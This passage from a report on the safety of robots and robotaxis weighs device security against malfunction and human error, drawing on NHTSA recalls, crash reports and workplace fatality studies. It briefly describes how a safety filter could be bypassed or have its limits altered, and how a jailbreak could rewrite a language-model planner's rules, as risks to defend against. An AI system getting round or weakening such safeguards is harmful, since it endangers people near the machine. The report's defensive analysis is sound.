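If machine learning itself performs a safety function, an independent body has to assess that part of the machine before the manufacturer may sell it. A conventional filter that limits a learned policy doesn't trigger this requirement, so the regulation gives manufacturers a reason to keep the final safeguard simple. The learned monitor for the G1 would probably need this assessment, because it determines when the robot must stop.

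### Protecting the filter

A filter can limit a policy only if every command goes through it. On a CAN bus or an unprotected ROS 2 network, another program can send a speed command straight to the motor controller, bypassing the filter. An intruder could also leave the filter running but change its settings. Reducing the minimum distance in the example from 0.5 metres to zero would let the robot approach until it touched the person, and the robot would still satisfy the filter's constraint. The people behind Triton targeted safety controllers for similar reasons.

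The protections from phones are useful for the filter, which needs signed software and settings, a separate partition or computer, and sole access to the motors. RoboGuard applies the same principle in a language-based system. It shields the language model that writes its rules from the prompts that reach the planner, so a jailbreak that works on the planner can't also rewrite the rules.

Research on physical safety remains fairly separate from research on cybersecurity. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity.

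The Siemens work cell shows why humanoids need both. The program that received the stop message ran on the G1's own computer, alongside the balancing software. On a G1 that still had either of the flaws Laflamme found, an intruder could discard the stop message even if the light curtain, safety controller and radio link all worked correctly. A factory arm would still have contactors to cut the power whatever the software did, but a walking robot can't safely use them, so even stopping it depends on device security.

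## What reported incidents show

Perfect device security would prevent only two of the five ways the kitchen robot might swing a hot pan at someone. Accident records give a rough idea of how often causes like these lead to real harm. The United States has detailed public records for roads, where robotaxis carry passengers, and for workplaces, where robots have been used for decades.

The causes fall into three groups. The first is intrusion, in which an unauthorised person or program commands or alters the machine. The second is a malfunction or misjudgement by the machine with no intruder involved. The third is human error or misuse, such as reaching into a robot's cage without switching the robot off. One accident can have several causes. In the Cruise collision, a human driver hit the pedestrian before the robotaxi misjudged what had happened.

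### Recalls of robotaxi software

A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, and fix it. A security flaw can lead to a recall, as the Jeep's did. But eight recalls by the robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox between May 2025 and November 2026 all concerned software that missed something or made a poor decision when no intruder was involved.

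Five of the eight are Waymo's. According to NHTSA, the company recalled 3,067 driving systems in 2025 because a car that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while the bus was still signalling traffic to stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 systems that might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on a fast road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 systems and describes 13 cases in April and May in which cars entered freeway construction zones in Arizona and California.

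Waymo filed the other two recalls in November. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), each appears to cover the company's entire driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes and the other police hand signals. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the hand-signal recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer.

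Zoox's recalls are smaller. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a rare situation in which a stationary vehicle could lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive off. The situation resembles the Cruise collision, although Zoox has a separate system that detects impacts and alerts its remote staff. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* covers 332 vehicles that crossed lane lines unnecessarily near intersections. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers 105 vehicles that might not respond to heavy smoke.

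Waymo installed its update for construction zones between 16 and 29 June, but its cars kept making similar mistakes. Rivers reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. After another Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic, California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. NHTSA is also looking into whether the school-bus update worked, since most of the violations happened after Waymo installed it.

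Device security can ensure that an update reaches a car unaltered, but not that the update works. Some security patches close a flaw completely, as SharkNinja's did, but an update that helps a car recognise construction zones only makes mistakes rarer, because nobody can list every way a road crew might arrange its cones.

Recalls are an imprecise measure of harm. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, and it recalled its fleet over flooding after a single event involving an empty car. Companies and regulators can also disagree about what counts as a defect. Before one recall in 2025, Zoox told NHTSA that in its preliminary view neither of the two issues was a defect, but it filed the recall anyway "in light of NHTSA's position".

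### Crash reports

Since June 2021, NHTSA has required companies that make or operate automated vehicles to report crashes. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A vehicle counts as involved even if it touched nothing, for instance if its braking contributed to a collision between two other cars. Companies must file a report if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. They have five days to report the most serious cases, such as a death or a collision with a pedestrian.

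Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, analysed 1,493 crashes involving automated vehicles from July 2021 to June 2025, of which 1,437 involved cars and other light vehicles. By his figures, another vehicle ran into the automated one from behind, from the side or while reversing in about 910 of these (63 per cent). The automated vehicle hit a pedestrian or an animal in 21.

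*Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (Espeland, 2026) quotes some of the companies' descriptions of incidents. In one, a passenger opened a door into the path of a passing SUV. In another, a car drove into a chain hanging across a car park. In a third, debris caught in a car's wheel well and started a fire.

The 910 crashes can't all be blamed on human drivers. A robotaxi that brakes unnecessarily may get hit from behind, and NHTSA acknowledges that automated driving can contribute to a crash even when the vehicle is stationary. Wiacek also sorted the crashes by movement and type of impact, with no category for hacking. A crash caused by a hacker would have been counted among the sideswipes or rear-end collisions, so his results don't show whether any of the cars were hacked.

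The reports can't show how safe the vehicles are per mile either, because NHTSA doesn't collect mileage with them. NHTSA expects companies to have about 5,400 reportable crashes of automated vehicles a year, more than three times as many as Wiacek analysed for a four-year period. The higher figure may mostly reflect the number of vehicles on the road. Waymo says its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, which could be true even while the total rises. NHTSA also said in an earlier summary that several companies might report the same crash, so there were more reports than crashes.

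Driver-assistance systems are harder to classify because a human driver has to supervise them. *On Robots Killing People* (Schneier and Ottenheimer, 2023) cites official estimates that Tesla's Autopilot had been implicated in more than 40 deaths since January 2016. It describes cars that misread road markings, veered into trees or ran red lights. In such cases the software misjudged the road and the driver failed to correct it in time, and perfect device security would not have helped with either problem.

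### Robots at work

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths. Stationary robots were involved in 83 per cent of them, and in 78 per cent a robot moving under its own power struck the victim. Many of those struck were doing maintenance on the robot.

An earlier count by NIOSH, the US workplace safety research institute where Layne works, found 61 deaths from 1992 to 2015, according to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*. That is more deaths than Layne found, over a shorter period, so the two counts must have used different criteria or methods. Researchers often have to find these cases by searching for keywords, as *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020* (2026) did, so their totals depend on how people described the machines.

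Sanders, Sener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, studied non-fatal harm as well. They used reports of severe injuries, which employers must send to OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator. OSHA counts an injury as severe if it leads to a hospital stay, an amputation or the loss of an eye. They found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022, 54 involving stationary robots and 23 involving mobile ones. They recommend guards, sensors that can detect a single hand or foot, and ways to limit finger amputations after contact, all of which are functional safety measures. They also ask for more detailed accident descriptions, which would make causes easier to establish.

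The first recorded death involving a robot had more than one cause. In 1979, workers at a Ford casting plant thought a robot was running too slowly, so someone asked Robert Williams, aged 25, to climb into a storage rack and help. The one-ton robot kept working and hit him in the head. A malfunction may have started this, but a person decided to send him in, and the robot had no way to detect him.

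Accounts differ on why a Kawasaki robot killed Kenji Urada in 1981. Schneier and Ottenheimer repeat a legal scholar's claim that the robot had worked out that pushing him into another machine was the best way to remove a threat. Readers of their essay objected, citing a newspaper report that Urada had apparently jumped over a fence that would have cut the power if he had opened it, and then brushed against the on-switch. The newspaper's version is much more believable for a factory robot of that period, and neither version involves anyone hacking the robot.

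### Robots in public places

Evidence about service robots is thinner. In 2016 a security robot at a shopping centre in California knocked down a toddler, according to his parents. Its maker, Knightscope, said the boy had run into the robot. Schneier and Ottenheimer also mention Stephen Pettitt, a British patient who died after robot-assisted surgery. The inquest examined the surgeon's lack of training with the robot, which suggests human error more than a fault in the machine.

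None of the sources named in this section documents an injury caused by a humanoid. Few humanoids have worked among the public, so this is weak evidence that they are safe.

### The three causes compared

| Cause | What the records contain | Would perfect device security have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | No confirmed injury from a hacked robot or robotaxi in the named sources | Yes, if there had been one |
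| Malfunction or misjudgement | All eight Waymo and Zoox recalls, 2025–2026; the dragging of the pedestrian in the Cruise collision | No |
| Human error or misuse | Probably most of the 910 or so crashes in which another vehicle hit an automated one, 2021–2025 | No |
| Mixed or unclear | Many of the 41 workplace deaths (1992–2017) and 77 severe workplace accidents (2015–2022); the Autopilot deaths | Probably not |

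On this evidence, computer security is not enough to make robots and other embodied AI safe. Perfectly securing every robot and robotaxi in these records would have prevented few of the accidents, and possibly none. The records provide no test of the narrower claim that device security is enough against attackers, because they contain no confirmed attack.

In industrial plants, by contrast, intrusions such as Stuxnet have caused physical damage that perfect device security would have prevented. These attacks also rule out the explanation that nobody can cause physical damage by hacking.

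Most known takeovers of robots are demonstrations by researchers, but in 2024 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that strangers had taken over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American homes. The attackers shouted abuse through the speakers and, in one house, used the vacuum to chase the family's dog. The vacuums were too small to do much harm, but the attackers had no apparent motive beyond amusement, and people could take over stronger robots for the same reason.

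### Why the past may mislead

Attackers usually have more to gain from an industrial plant than from a robot. A government can set back a rival's nuclear programme by breaking centrifuges, but an attacker gains very little by hijacking a robot lawnmower. Thieves already use electronic devices to unlock and start cars, because they can sell the cars. Robots will become more attractive targets as businesses depend on them more. A gang that could stop every robot in a warehouse could demand a ransom, as gangs already do after locking a company's office computers. Judging by the database of robot flaws, such a gang would probably get in without much trouble.

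The small number of severe accidents also limits what they can show. Even if investigators had ruled out an intruder in all 77 workplace accidents, the true share of such accidents involving an intruder could still have been about 4 per cent.

Investigators may also have missed some intrusions. Staff at first missed the Triton and Polish attacks, even though both plants had engineers on site. A manufacturer may not hear about a crash, either. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's driver-assistance system. Ford learned of one two weeks later from a social media post, and of the other a month later, when federal investigators called. *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry* also notes "significant underreporting" in the OSHA workplace data that Sanders and colleagues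 used.

Some commenters on NHTSA's crash-reporting rules asked for independent checks of the reports, including logs that nobody could alter unnoticed. NHTSA declined, partly because checks would delay the reports and partly because the rules did not cover vehicle design requirements. The agency also reviews police and media reports and can open its own investigations. But much of the evidence about a robotaxi crash comes from the car's own computers, and an intruder who controlled them might be able to alter that evidence.

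The likelihood of a hidden intrusion depends on the machine. Robotaxis record a great deal, and their operators study crashes closely, so an intruder would have to be careful to go unnoticed. Few factory robots of the 1990s were reachable from outside the building, so a hacker almost certainly didn't cause the death of a worker who was repairing one. Hidden intrusions are harder to rule out for recent machines with a network connection and poor logs, including many household robots.

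A count of past events can also miss a rare disaster. Suppose ordinary accidents in a large fleet injure 10 people a year, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that an intruder takes over the whole fleet and injures 1,000. Both risks average 10 injuries a year, so they deserve equal attention. But there is about a 90 per cent chance that ten years will pass without a takeover, and the records would then show about 100 injuries from ordinary accidents and none from intrusion. These numbers are invented, but anyone who used the table above to set a security budget could spend far too little for the same reason.

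Another weakness of the workplace figures is that most of these robots ran no learned policy. Murashov and colleagues observe that most industrial robots are unaware of their surroundings. A robot that repeats a fixed movement can kill people who enter its path. A robot with a learned policy might see them and stop, or it might move unexpectedly. Perlo and colleagues mention several reports that injuries increased at industrial sites after AI-controlled robots arrived. The increase may come from the pace of work rather than the policies, since people who work alongside faster machines often have to work faster.

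Robotaxis are a better guide to learned policies, because much of their software is trained and they operate among people who never agreed to work with a robot. Their recalls have been for mistakes of judgement, which is consistent with learned policies causing accidents without any attacker. But driving has clearer rules than housework and involves less physical contact, so the robotaxi record may understate the risk from robots in homes.

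Robots in homes may not produce comparable records. NHTSA's reporting rules cover vehicles on public roads, and OSHA's cover people at work, so neither agency would receive a report if a kitchen robot scalded a child. The injury might appear in hospital records like those Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-2.0 used, but they probably wouldn't show who was logged in to the robot, because a doctor doesn't need to know that to treat a burn.
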